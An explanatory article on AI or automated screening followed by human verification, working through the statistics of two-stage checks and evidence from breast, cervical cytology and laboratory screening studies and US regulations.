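# AI screening followed by human verification in laboratories and classrooms

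## How a two-stage check works and what it can catch

Many laboratories and classrooms now use a two-stage workflow to examine items such as blood smears, cervical cells, exam answers and essays. A machine sorts or scores every item first, and a person then checks some or all of them. The automated pass, which may run on fixed rules or a trained model, is called the screen. The human pass is called manual verification, in which a qualified person confirms, changes or rejects the screen's output. The main attraction of this workflow is that it saves experts time. The drawback is that some results may go into a patient's file or a student's record without anyone having looked at the item. A named person or body, called the accountable person, has to answer for those results too.

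Suppose a nurse in a small clinic suspects malaria. A technician spreads a drop of the patient's blood on glass, stains it and puts the slide in a scanner, which focuses automatically and photographs the smear, often at several depths so that no area stays blurred. A trained model searches the images for parasites and gives the slide a score. If the score is above a set number, the threshold, the slide becomes a flagged item, and a microscopist, perhaps in another city, opens the images and decides whether the dark specks are parasites or grains of stain. A decision that goes against the screen is called an override. If the score is below the threshold, the slide becomes a cleared item, and the clinic reports no malaria without anyone looking at the images. The scanning and scoring already work in modest settings. A review by von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues (2026), *AI-Supported Digital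 Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, found 22 studies from small laboratories, 12 of them on blood, and five studies reported 20 to 40 minutes from sample to diagnosis.

An exam answer can go through the same two-stage process. A model reads the student's text, proposes a mark, such as four out of six, and estimates how likely that mark is to be right. If the estimate is below an agreed value, the answer goes to the teacher. Here, a high estimate lets the answer through instead of stopping it.

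### Who looks at what

The malaria slide followed a plan in which people check only flagged items. Medicine has long done something similar with two laboratory tests. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) point out that laboratories confirm HIV and hepatitis B and C by giving a second test only to people whose first test was positive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an essay on neglected tropical diseases, adds that the second test can be slower and more expensive than the first because few people receive it. When AI does the screening, expert review serves as the second test.

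A two-stage check can also be described as people checking everything except the items the AI has cleared. The logic is the same because a person still sees whatever the screen does not clear, but the threshold is set differently and leaves a different amount to read. This approach is most appealing where nearly everything is normal. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend almost all their screening time on healthy women.

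Researchers in breast screening have compared many ways of dividing the work between AI and radiologists. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Most of the studies were simulations using old images. One team set its threshold at the lowest score that still covered every cancer the radiologists had found in a validation set. Another chose a threshold that would screen out about half the examinations. Across the designs that sorted examinations by score, recalls for further tests fell by 11% and cancer detection stayed level with ordinary double reading. In pathology, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis* describes work by Gehrung and colleagues on cells collected from the gullet with a small sponge that the patient swallows. Their software sorted the slides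 into eight groups by finding and confidence, and five of those groups could go without a pathologist's review.

In some breast-screening designs, the software also recalls the women with the highest scores without a radiologist's review, and a radiologist reads only the scans with middle scores. This saves more time, but a radiologist can no longer stop false alarms among the highest scores.

People can instead check every machine draft. A radiologist reads each mammogram with the software's marks on the screen, or a teacher receives each essay with a suggested grade. The person still makes the whole decision. The time saved depends on how much faster it is to check a draft than to do the work from scratch. Sossavi and colleagues also describe a Swedish trial in which radiologists read every examination, with two readers for images in the highest risk band and one for the rest.

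When volumes are very large, experts may re-examine only a random sample of the machine's results and let the rest stand. This corrects few individual errors, since re-reading 5% of the essays will find about 5% of the wrong grades. The sample is more useful for estimating how often the machine errs, which can help set the threshold before anyone relies on it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, applied this approach to software that answers questions about financial reports. Experts judged a set of pilot answers, and a statistical test then picked a threshold that kept errors among the unreviewed answers under 5%. As expert judgments accumulated, the share of answers that could be released unread rose from 2.5% to about 24%, with an error rate near 1.2%. Simpler rules, which released answers after a run of high scores, either broke the 5% limit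 or released at most 1.3% of the answers. An exam board that wants to release some machine marks unread faces the same problem, although exam scripts differ from financial tables.

The order can also be reversed, with software checking human judgments. At a breast screening service in Aberdeen, two human readers judged the mammograms of 10,889 women in the usual way, without seeing the software's results until they had finished. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, then had people review the 1,345 cases that the software had flagged and the readers had passed. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Most of these reviews took half a minute or less. The extra step increased recalls by 11.3% and the amount of reading by about 6%.

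In the Aberdeen study, the AI software did not read every mammogram. An old coding error kept images from 4,992 women from reaching it, and it did not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. No woman went unexamined, because two people were reading every mammogram anyway. In a workflow where people see only flagged items, somebody has to decide beforehand whether an item the AI never scored counts as flagged or cleared. Counting it as cleared would be a serious mistake, since neither the AI nor a person would have examined it.

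### The quantities that matter

To measure how well a two-stage check works, evaluators must define a "positive". On a malaria slide, it is a parasite. In a check of machine marking, it might be an answer that the machine marked incorrectly, and in a cheating inquiry, a student who cheated. Evaluators also need to judge both stages against a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth.

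Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that a stage, or the whole workflow, catches. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it correctly calls negative. A screen with 95% sensitivity misses one positive in twenty, and a screen with 90% specificity wrongly flags one negative in ten. If a higher score means more suspicion, lowering the threshold flags more true positives but also more harmless items. The Aberdeen software came with four vendor settings, ranging from the highest specificity to the highest sensitivity, and de Vries and colleagues combined them into 17 workflows. No setting was best on every measure. The stricter of the two settings they considered for the extra look would have recalled fewer women but found one fewer cancer.

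Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive. It doesn't appear in the definitions of sensitivity or specificity, but it largely decides what a flag is worth. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged items that are truly positive:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

When positives are rare, false alarms outnumber true ones because they come from a much larger pool of negatives. Pokharel and colleagues modelled a rapid Covid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity in 100,000 people. At a prevalence of 20%, the test flags 16,400 people, of whom 14,000 have the infection. At a prevalence of 0.05%, roughly what a border check might encounter, it flags 3,034 people, of whom only 35 have the infection. The test is equally sensitive and specific in both settings, but a person checking its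 flags at the border would reject about 99 in every 100.

### Checking flagged items only

Suppose a screen with sensitivity Se1 and specificity Sp1 passes its flagged items to a checker with sensitivity Se2 and specificity Sp2, and the checker's word is final. A positive item survives to the end only if the screen flags it and the checker then confirms it. A negative item ends as a false alarm only if the screen wrongly flags it and the checker wrongly confirms it. So:

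Overall sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2)

The formulas are exact if Se2 is the share of flagged positives that the checker confirms and Sp2 is the share of flagged negatives that the checker rejects, because they then only multiply one share by another. Often, though, the available figures come from a study in which the checker read an ordinary mix of items, and using them means assuming that the errors of the two stages are unrelated. That is a big assumption, because the negatives a screen flags tend to look like positives and may well fool a person more often than the average negative would. *Two-test algorithms* describes the matching effect among positives: when two tests tend to agree, the follow-up test is more sensitive among items that were positive on the first test than among those that were negative.

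*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a veterinary study of an intestinal disease in sheep, corrects the figures for a two-stage check by adding a covariance term, which measures how far the two tests' results move together on the same animals. If Se and Sp are each test's separate sensitivity and specificity, the overall sensitivity is Se1 × Se2 plus the covariance among infected animals, and the overall specificity is 1 − ((1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2) + the covariance among uninfected animals). When the results tend to move together, the two-stage check therefore has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than it would if the tests were independent.

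In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, 2% are positive. The AI screen has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On the items it flags, the human checker has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Screen clears, nobody looks | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Screen flags, checker reads | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
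| Checker rejects | about 10 | about 960 | about 970 |
| Checker confirms | about 180 | about 20 | about 200 |

The person reads 1,170 items instead of 10,000. Only 16% of the items the screen flags are positive (its positive predictive value), but after the person's check, about 90% of the items still called positive are. Overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and overall specificity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.02, or 99.8%.

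The human check reduces false alarms from 980 to about 20, but it increases missed positives from 10 to about 20 because the checker wrongly rejects about 10 that the screen had flagged. A perfect checker would eliminate the false alarms but still miss the 10 positives that the screen cleared, because the checker sees only flagged items.

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive a general bound on sensitivity. If a final positive requires both tests to be positive, the combined sensitivity cannot exceed that of either test. Under this rule, which the statistical literature calls "believe the negative", a negative at either stage makes the final result negative.

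Of the 20 missed positives in the table, 10 were examined and rejected by the checker, a qualified person whose decisions a colleague could later review. The AI screen cleared the other 10, and the only record of why is a score and a threshold that somebody chose, perhaps months earlier. Those 10 are among 8,830 cleared items, roughly one in 900, so a casual look through the cleared items would probably not find one.

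The loss of true cases is easier to see when the screen is weak. Pokharel and colleagues followed a rapid test of 70% sensitivity with a laboratory test of 90% sensitivity, given only to people whose rapid test was positive. Together, the tests detected 12,600 of 20,000 infected people, whereas the laboratory test alone would have detected 18,000. But using both tests cut false positives to 48, from 2,400 with the rapid test alone, and required 16,400 laboratory tests instead of 100,000. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed case is, and I suspect many arguments about these workflows are really about that.

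Within this plan, the only way to make the screen miss fewer positives is to lower its threshold. Suppose a lower threshold gives the screen 99% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The screen then misses only 2 of the 200 positives, and the workflow finds about 188 instead of 180. But the checker has to read 3,138 items, nearly 2,000 more than before. The calculation also assumes that the checker stays as accurate with almost three times as much to read and a smaller share of positives among the items. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated workflows also assume that workload does not affect readers' performance.

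### When either reader can raise the alarm

A different rule calls an item positive if either the machine or the person does. The person then has to read at least everything the screen did not flag, so most of the saving disappears. In return, a positive escapes only if both miss it:

Overall sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se1)(1 − Se2)

Overall specificity = Sp1 × Sp2

If the checker's 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity hold for all 10,000 items, combined sensitivity rises to 99.75%, leaving an average of 0.5 missed positives. Combined specificity drops to 88.2%, which means about 1,156 false alarms instead of 20. The Covid model shows the same trade-off. When people with a negative rapid test were given the laboratory test, the two tests together found 19,400 of the 20,000 infections and raised 3,952 false alarms.

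Real programmes have had mixed results with this rule. In one German replay in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, letting either the software or a single radiologist trigger a recall found the same number of cancers as double reading, but raised recalls from 13.4% to 25.5% of women. That is a worst case, since the replay left out the meeting at which radiologists would have dismissed some of those recalls. A Turkish study of the same rule did not find such a large increase, but its researchers had chosen the threshold afterwards, using their own test data. A common compromise is to send disagreements to another person. For photographs of the retina, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* put the human effort under that compromise at 1.02 to 1.11 readings per image, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 with two human readers.

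The 99.75% sensitivity figure is unreliable because it comes from multiplying the two 5% miss rates, which assumes that items the machine misses are no harder than others for the person. If both tend to miss the same faint, smudged or unusual items, the gain is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two readers' results on positive items, the covariance correction lowers sensitivity to about 97.4%, or about five missed positives in 200 instead of an average of 0.5. If the two miss exactly the same items, sensitivity stays at 95%, the same as with one reader.

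*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stool test for bowel cancer that caught 9 of 10 cancers. If errors were independent, repeating the test and accepting either positive should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the repeat test missed the same cancer. Ten cancers are very few, and a test repeated on the same patient is more likely to share its errors than a machine and a person are. Still, the example shows how inaccurate a calculation that assumes independence can be.

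A model and a human checker can make the same errors because they often look at the same image, and neither can find what the image does not show. The model may also have learned its task from human labels. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) examined 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference answer was a human reading of the same image or came from a source the reviewers could not determine. Yet in one series of human jaws, a single digital X-ray view had revealed only 27% of the lesions that tissue sections confirmed. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with people reading the same images, but 47.9% when compared with separate three-dimensional scans. Alkhattab and Bokhary do not claim that every model repeats the errors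 of the people who labeled its training data, since the direction of the effect depends on how the model's errors relate to the reader's, and most study designs cannot reveal that.

A checker who sees the machine's answer can also repeat its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence deserves. It produces omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, takes this distinction from Mosier and colleagues. The Aberdeen team guarded against the bias in routine reading by hiding the software's opinion until the readers had decided. A workflow that sends people only flagged items cannot do the same, because the checker knows that every item was flagged. Mixing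 in some cleared items without marking them is a partial remedy, but it gives the checker more to read.

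## Cervical smears: the machine picks the cells, a cytologist reads them

In cervical screening, the machine usually searches each slide and chooses which cells a person will look at, whereas in the malaria example it cleared whole slides. A person reads every woman's slide but may see only a small part of it. Abnormal cells can be missed because the machine did not choose them or because the person judged them normal. In a large English trial, the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells in most of the cases of disease that machine-assisted reading missed.

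A cervical smear, or Pap test, checks for cells that may lead to cancer if untreated. A doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix into a vial of fluid, and the laboratory spreads a thin layer in a round spot on a glass slide and stains it. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the US device regulator's account of one screening machine, a spot holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells. In manual reading, a cytologist, a specialist trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines the whole spot under a microscope. If everything looks normal, the cytologist usually issues the result alone. Anything suspicious goes to a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue.

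American laboratories report results using the Bethesda System, which runs from negative through borderline changes (ASC-US, atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance), low-grade changes (LSIL) and high-grade changes (HSIL) to cancer. Another category, ASC-H, covers atypical cells that might be high-grade.

All of these are opinions about loose cells. To find out whether a woman has disease, a doctor takes a piece of tissue (a biopsy), and a pathologist grades any precancerous change, called cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN), from 1 to 3. CIN2+ means grade 2, grade 3 or cancer. A biopsy is a much better reference standard than rereading the smear, but women with normal smears rarely have one, so many studies use a weaker standard.

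### From 22 fields to a gallery of cells

Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which won US approval in 2003, scans the slide and picks 22 fields of view, each a small patch of the spot of cells. A cytologist then looks at each field through a microscope that moves to it automatically. If all of them look normal, the cytologist can sign the slide out as negative without seeing the rest, but if even one looks suspicious, the cytologist has to read the whole slide by hand (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*).

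A single doubtful cell is therefore enough to trigger a full search of the slide, which may reveal worse cells elsewhere. But if all the abnormal cells lie outside the 22 fields, or the cytologist mistakes them for normal ones, the slide does not get a full search.

Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint GS Imaging System also guides the cytologist to selected fields. It ranks whole slides by how abnormal they appear and can mark about a fifth of them "no further review". In a laboratory that uses this option, nobody looks at those slides, so they are cleared items, like the low-scoring malaria slides.

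Hologic's newer machine, the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, received US clearance in February 2024. It scans the whole spot at several depths and combines the sharpest parts into one image of more than six billion pixels. A neural network then picks out single cells and clusters that look important, and the cytologist sees them as a gallery of tiles beside the image of the whole spot. The gallery has five rows of six tiles, and the reader can open six more in each row, for a total of 60 tiles from a slide with thousands of cells. The algorithm fills the first four rows with abnormal cells if it finds any, and then with cells that help show whether the sample is good enough to judge. The last row is for signs of infection.

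The reader can also move around the image of the whole spot, and should go back to the glass slide if the diagnosis is still uncertain. But unlike an abnormal field on the ThinPrep imager, an abnormal tile does not automatically lead to a full search. Readers can diagnose from the gallery, which saves time and makes the choice of tiles more important. Hologic's instructions for American users, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), tell readers to examine the entire gallery because the tiles are in no order of priority. Hologic adds that nobody has evaluated how well readers do with only the image of the whole spot.

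The FDA authorised a fixed version of the algorithm, which does not learn from the slides it processes. Under the agency's summary, the cytologist or pathologist who reads the images is responsible for the interpretation. The reader therefore answers for a whole slide after looking at images selected by the software.

### The Manchester trial

The best evidence on the two older machines comes from *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a study of samples from 72,837 women screened in Greater Manchester, England, between 2006 and 2009. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the slides to manual reading only. The other 48,271 slides were read both manually and with machine assistance, and the worse result determined the woman's follow-up. All women with high-grade changes went for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Women with milder changes went only if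 they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

Because women with two negative readings had no further examination, nobody knows how much disease both methods missed. The trial could still compare them. Both methods read the same slides, so the unknown total of diseased women cancels out of the ratio between their sensitivities:

Relative sensitivity = CIN2+ cases found by assisted reading / CIN2+ cases found by manual reading

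Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for CIN2+ (relative sensitivity 0.92) and 5% less sensitive for CIN3 or worse. If manual reading detected CIN2+ in 80 of every 100 women who had it, assisted reading would detect it in about 74.

One published account of the trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.95 for the 0.92, and the other gives 0.89 to 0.95. The narrower interval is more plausible, because a confidence interval for a ratio is normally about symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 0.89 and 0.95 are almost equally far from 0.92, while 0.85 is much farther away. Both intervals lie entirely below 1, so the conclusion is the same with either.

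Assisted reading was less sensitive, but it let cytologists read 60% to 80% more slides a day. At the prices the manufacturers quoted, each case of CIN2+ still cost slightly more to find with assisted reading (£2,892) than with manual reading (£2,838). Specificity was 0.6% higher with assisted reading, but Kitchener and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter clinically and recommended against using the machines.

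Machine-assisted reading missed cases mostly because the reader did not recognise abnormalities that the machine had presented, rather than because the machine had guided the reader to the wrong places. Many of these abnormalities were low-grade. Manual reading alone found 192 low-grade abnormalities with a positive HPV test, and another 47 that were high-grade.

In the formula for checking flagged items, the main problem was Se2, the sensitivity of the person, so a better search algorithm would not have fixed most of it. The trial did not establish why people passed cells that they questioned when they searched the same slide manually. A manual reader may have several chances to become suspicious, because they come across abnormal cells several times while crossing the slide, whereas an assisted reader may get only one or two. Boredom may also have contributed, as the cytologists generally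 found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read by hand. They may also have trusted the machine too much, but the trial did not test for automation bias.

FocalPoint marked 22% of slides "no further review", meaning that nobody would need to read them. Those slides contained only 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected, about a seventh of what they would have contained if disease had been spread evenly. The team could count these misses because people had also read the slides manually, whereas a laboratory that archived them unread would not have discovered the misses. The option was even more reliable when the researchers restricted it to routine screening slides, excluding those from women under closer follow-up.

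The team therefore advised against using the technology in the way that kept a person involved with every slide, but was much more favourable to letting it clear a fifth of slides without a human reader. This does not mean that leaving people out is generally safer, because FocalPoint was picking the easiest slides, and the 3.1% would add to whatever readers missed among the rest. Kitchener and colleagues expected this option to save money even if laboratories kept a quick manual check on the cleared slides.

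MAVARIC tested machines from the 2000s, which predate the kind of neural networks Genius uses, so its results don't show how well current algorithms find abnormal cells. Cytologists can still fail to recognise those cells once they are on the screen.

### What Genius finds and what its readers miss

For its US application, Hologic tested Genius on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams, each with a cytologist and a pathologist, read all of that site's slides by hand, then with the ThinPrep imager and finally with Genius, waiting at least two weeks between rounds. A separate panel of cytologists and pathologists read the slides to set the reference standard. In the table, "any abnormality" means ASC-US or worse and "high-grade" means HSIL or worse.

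| | Manual | ThinPrep imager | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, any abnormality | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| Specificity, any abnormality | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Sensitivity, high-grade | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| Specificity, high-grade | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

Genius readers caught more of the high-grade slides than manual readers but also raised more false alarms. With both methods, readers correctly labelled cancer slides in 64 of 96 readings. They called a cancer slide negative in four readings with Genius and one with manual review, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

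The improvement for high-grade slides also depends heavily on one laboratory. At site 3, readers recognised only 54.4% of them manually and 83.8% with Genius. At site 2, sensitivity fell from 87.4% to 77.5% with Genius. Without site 3, readers were right on 528 of 654 high-grade readings with Genius and 524 manually, while specificity was still almost two percentage points lower with Genius. The machine might therefore help a laboratory a lot if its manual reading is weak, but might make results somewhat worse if it is strong. Hologic warns that performance may vary between sites.

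The order of the rounds may also have helped Genius, since it always came last, after the teams had seen every case twice. Shuffling the slides and waiting two weeks would have made individual cases harder to remember, but the teams would still have had the practice from the earlier rounds.

The mix of slides also differed from that in routine screening. The panel judged about 36% of the satisfactory slides abnormal, several times the usual share. Genius readers called 2.2% of the normal slides ASC-H or worse, while at a Dallas laboratory that later used the machine routinely, only 0.6% of all cases received such a result. Readers who know that a third of the slides are abnormal may well be quicker to suspect disease, so these specificity figures can't be assumed to hold in routine screening.

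A smaller test helps to roughly separate the machine's misses from the reader's. Hologic took 30 abnormal slides from the main study and scanned each nine times, on three scanners. Three cytologists, who did not know the diagnoses, recorded what they saw in every tile. In all 810 evaluations, they found at least one abnormal object in the gallery. This suggests that the algorithm almost always selects at least one abnormal object from an abnormal slide for the reader to see.

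Yet in the main study, Genius readers called 8.3% of abnormal slides negative, only slightly less than the 9.9% with manual reading. Once again, most misses seem to have happened after the machine had picked the cells. Misses were also more common when the gallery contained fewer abnormal objects. Readers called 24.6% of borderline slides negative, which had a median of six abnormal objects in the gallery, but only 3.0% of high-grade slides, which had a median of 18.

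Thirty slides are a small sample, and a cytologist who has to write down a judgment on every tile is likely to look harder than one with a queue of cases waiting. Experts also often disagree on what counts as borderline, so some of these "misses" may be reasonable opinions. When the cytologists examined the galleries of five normal slides in the same way, they raised false alarms, marking at least one object as abnormal in 16% of the evaluations.

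### Twice as fast, but compared with what?

The Dallas laboratory, ProPath, first tried Genius on 1,500 consecutive cases from one week. Murphy and colleagues had two pairs of readers, each a cytologist and a pathologist, review the cases twice, two weeks apart, once with Genius and once with the ThinPrep imager. One pair started with Genius and the other with the imager, so that the order would not favor either machine.

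The average review took 138 seconds with the ThinPrep imager and 70 seconds with Genius, including any pathologist's time. The estimated time staff spent loading, carrying and filing glass slides also fell from 5 hours 18 minutes a day to 1 hour 6 minutes. These time savings are easy to believe because measuring them does not require knowing which women had disease.

Accuracy is harder to judge. The laboratory had originally signed out 1,402 cases as negative, and the readers agreed with 96.1% of those results when using the ThinPrep imager and 92.0% when using Genius (54 and 112 disagreements). It had signed out only 87 cases as abnormal, and the readers agreed with 75.9% of those results with the imager and 85.1% with Genius, a difference that could be chance.

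Readers using Genius called more slides abnormal, but the study cannot show whether they were right. Its reference standard was the original sign-out diagnosis, from a laboratory whose normal workflow used the ThinPrep imager. An extra abnormal call therefore counted as an error whether Genius had revealed disease that the first reading missed or had made harmless cells look alarming. Biopsies could have distinguished the two, but Murphy and colleagues had no biopsy results when they did their analysis. They suggest that readers were still learning the new system, which may be true, though it is also the explanation a team would be expected to prefer.

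The researchers decided when planning the study that a rise of more than two percentage points in abnormal results would matter clinically. Readers called 6.3% of cases abnormal with the imager and 10.0% with Genius, a difference of 3.7 points. The paper concludes from the 87 abnormal cases that Genius saved time without compromising accuracy, and gives this difference rather little weight.

Another study shows how unreliable a sign-out diagnosis can be as a reference. At the University of Michigan, Cantley, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening using the Genius Digital Diagnostics*, made fresh slides from 319 recent samples and had staff read each one by microscope and with Genius. The exact diagnosis matched the original in 55.8% of cases by microscope and 62.1% with Genius. Of 48 samples originally called ASC-US, readers gave the same answer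 for 7 by microscope and 11 with Genius. A fresh slide holds different cells from the original, which would explain some of the disagreement, and the team had chosen many difficult cases. Still, when experts using the traditional method depart from the original diagnosis this often, small differences in agreement do not prove much about disease. Reviews at Michigan were also faster with Genius, averaging 3.2 minutes compared with 5.9 by microscope.

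ProPath adopted Genius for routine work in August 2024. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, compared 512,177 of the laboratory's cases from before and after the change. The average number of cases each cytologist read per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. About eight cytologists a day handled the volume that had needed about ten, and the average time to a negative result fell from 79 hours to 65.

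A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the machine's effect from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Of the eight cytologists with steady records, four were newcomers who only read smears, and one of them went from 61 cases a day to 122. Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement might have come with experience on the old imager. The other four were senior staff with additional duties, and their increases were much smaller. One went from 94 cases a day to 99, a change that could have been due to chance.

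Some of the work also moved to the pathologists. They reviewed 145 cases a day after the change, up from 106, because the cytologists were passing on more abnormal slides. Negative results fell from 93.8% of cases to 91.8%. A rise in ASC-US from 3.0% to 4.1% accounted for more than half of that drop, while ASC-H or worse rose only from 0.5% to 0.6%. Weatherhead and colleagues describe this shift as better detection of disease, but acknowledge that inexperience with the system may explain some of it. Without biopsies, the shift could equally reflect more borderline calls on healthy women, each of whom may face another test and weeks of worry.

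Hologic employees co-authored all three studies: two of the eight authors on the 1,500-case comparison and one each on the Michigan and half-million-case papers. That is no reason to dismiss the timings. But the accuracy results can be read more or less favourably, so it would help if an independent group followed the extra abnormal results through to biopsy.

### Rereading the negatives

US law already requires laboratories to re-examine some smears that a person has called negative. The rules are in 42 CFR 493.1274 and apply to laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

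At least 10% of the cases that cytologists interpret as negative must have a second review before the laboratory reports the results. These must include some cases chosen at random and some from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. The second reader must be a supervisor or a sufficiently experienced cytologist. According to the New York State Department of Health (2015), laboratories should identify high-risk patients from the information they have, including earlier test results, and must write their own policy for selecting cases.

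A technical supervisor, in practice usually a pathologist, must confirm every slide that a cytologist considers abnormal or that shows reactive or reparative changes, and must sign the report. When a woman has a high-grade or cancerous result, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. If it finds a mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue a corrected report. This review is a slow way to find misses, but it covers the slides where they are most likely to be.

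The 10% review will correct few mistakes by itself because the sample is small, though adding high-risk patients improves the odds. The review also measures the first reader's accuracy. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, the cytology specialist Gary Gill (2012) argued that the worse the rescreening is, the better the original screening appears. If the second reader overlooks the same cells, the first reader's record will look perfect, and a laboratory may have little reason to want a stricter second reader.

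A second reader who reviews the same Genius gallery can catch cells that the first reader misjudged, but not cells that the algorithm left out. The regulation's 10% rule does not specify a review method. At ProPath, senior cytologists do these reviews manually on the glass slide, so they can catch both kinds of error. Weatherhead and colleagues counted 65,060 quality-control cases, or 12.7% of the total.

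The 10% rule also leaves a gap for slides that no person reads, because it covers cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative. It would not cover slides that a laboratory left unread under FocalPoint's "no further review" option. For automated devices, the regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and the other applicable requirements, so much of the protection for an unread slide would depend on those instructions.

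### How many slides in a day

The reader is often the weak point, so limiting the reader's workload is also a safety measure. Under the eCFR rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and a person who reads that many must spread them over at least eight hours. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may read at most 50. The 100-slide limit is a maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target.

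Each cytologist also has a personal limit, which the technical supervisor sets and reassesses at least every six months. The supervisor bases it on the 10% review of negatives and on how often the cytologist's abnormal calls are confirmed. Gill's problem can therefore affect this limit as well as the error statistics, because the supervisor may leave the first reader's limit too high if the second reader misses the first reader's mistakes.

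For years it was unclear how to count a slide that a person had only partly viewed. The regulation has a half-slide rule, but it covers certain liquid-based slides from other parts of the body, not cervical smears. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a report in the pathologists' magazine CAP Today, described the confusion over whether a slide that needed both partial and full review should count as one or as one and a half. Faison's (2012) presentation to the same federal committee gives the ThinPrep imager's former limit as 200 slides a day.

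In 2010 the FDA settled on a formula, which CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010) reproduced. A slide on which the cytologist views only the selected fields counts as half a slide. A full manual review counts as one. A slide that gets both counts as one and a half, and the total may not exceed 100. If a share p of the slides needs a full review after the selected fields, the average slide counts as 0.5 + p, so:

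Maximum slides per day = 100 / (0.5 + p)

The limit is 200 slides if none needs a full review, about 167 if one in ten does, and back to 100 if half do. The formula removes much of the temptation to skip full reviews to keep up speed, but not all of it, because every full review still uses capacity.

Hologic applies the same values to Genius. A case that the cytologist reads only on the screen counts as half a slide, which allows up to 200 cases in an eight-hour day, or 2 minutes 24 seconds for each. The company supports this with timings from its four-site study, in which each of the 12 cytologists had a median review time between 46 and 148 seconds. Faster readers were no less accurate than slower ones, but people who naturally read quickly may also be good readers. The comparison does not show how accurate the same person is when hurried, or how accurate anyone is on the 200th case of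 the day, and the cytologists were not working on the study full-time.

The cytologists in the 1,500-case study averaged 65 seconds a case with Genius. At that speed, a person could in theory read more than 400 cases in eight hours, but the legal limit would stop them at less than half that number. In ordinary use at ProPath, even the fastest of the eight cytologists averaged about 122 cases a day, which by this count is about 61 slides if every case was read only on the screen.

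States can be stricter than the federal rules. New York's current standard allows 80 cervical slides a day, or 100 slides in total if some are from other parts of the body. A laboratory director can raise the 80-slide limit to 96 for an accurate, experienced person who reads only cervical smears. The federal 10% rule does not cover negatives that a pathologist was the first to read, but New York requires pathologists who do such first readings to have some method of verifying their negatives, such as exchanging slides with a colleague.

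In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the daily limit for cervical slides from the current 80 to 100, the same as the federal maximum, and ending the special permission for 96. If a Genius case counts as half a slide, the change would raise a New York cytologist's ceiling from 160 cases a day to 200. During a cytologist's first year with a semi-automated device, the laboratory would still have to reassess their workload limit at least every three months instead of every six.

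## Blood test results: routine values are released, exceptions go to a specialist

Most blood chemistry results can reach a doctor without anyone having read them, whereas a cytologist looks at part of almost every cervical smear. After the analyser measures the blood, software checks each result against a set of rules and either releases it or holds it for a specialist, a process laboratories call autoverification. The released results are cleared items, and the held ones are flagged items.

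The specialist reviews the numbers, the patient's earlier results and any warnings from the analyser, without looking at the blood itself, and must decide whether to trust the sample and the measurement. A "positive" here is a result that should not be released as it stands, whether or not the patient is ill, because an abnormal result may be correct and a normal one may come from another patient's tube.

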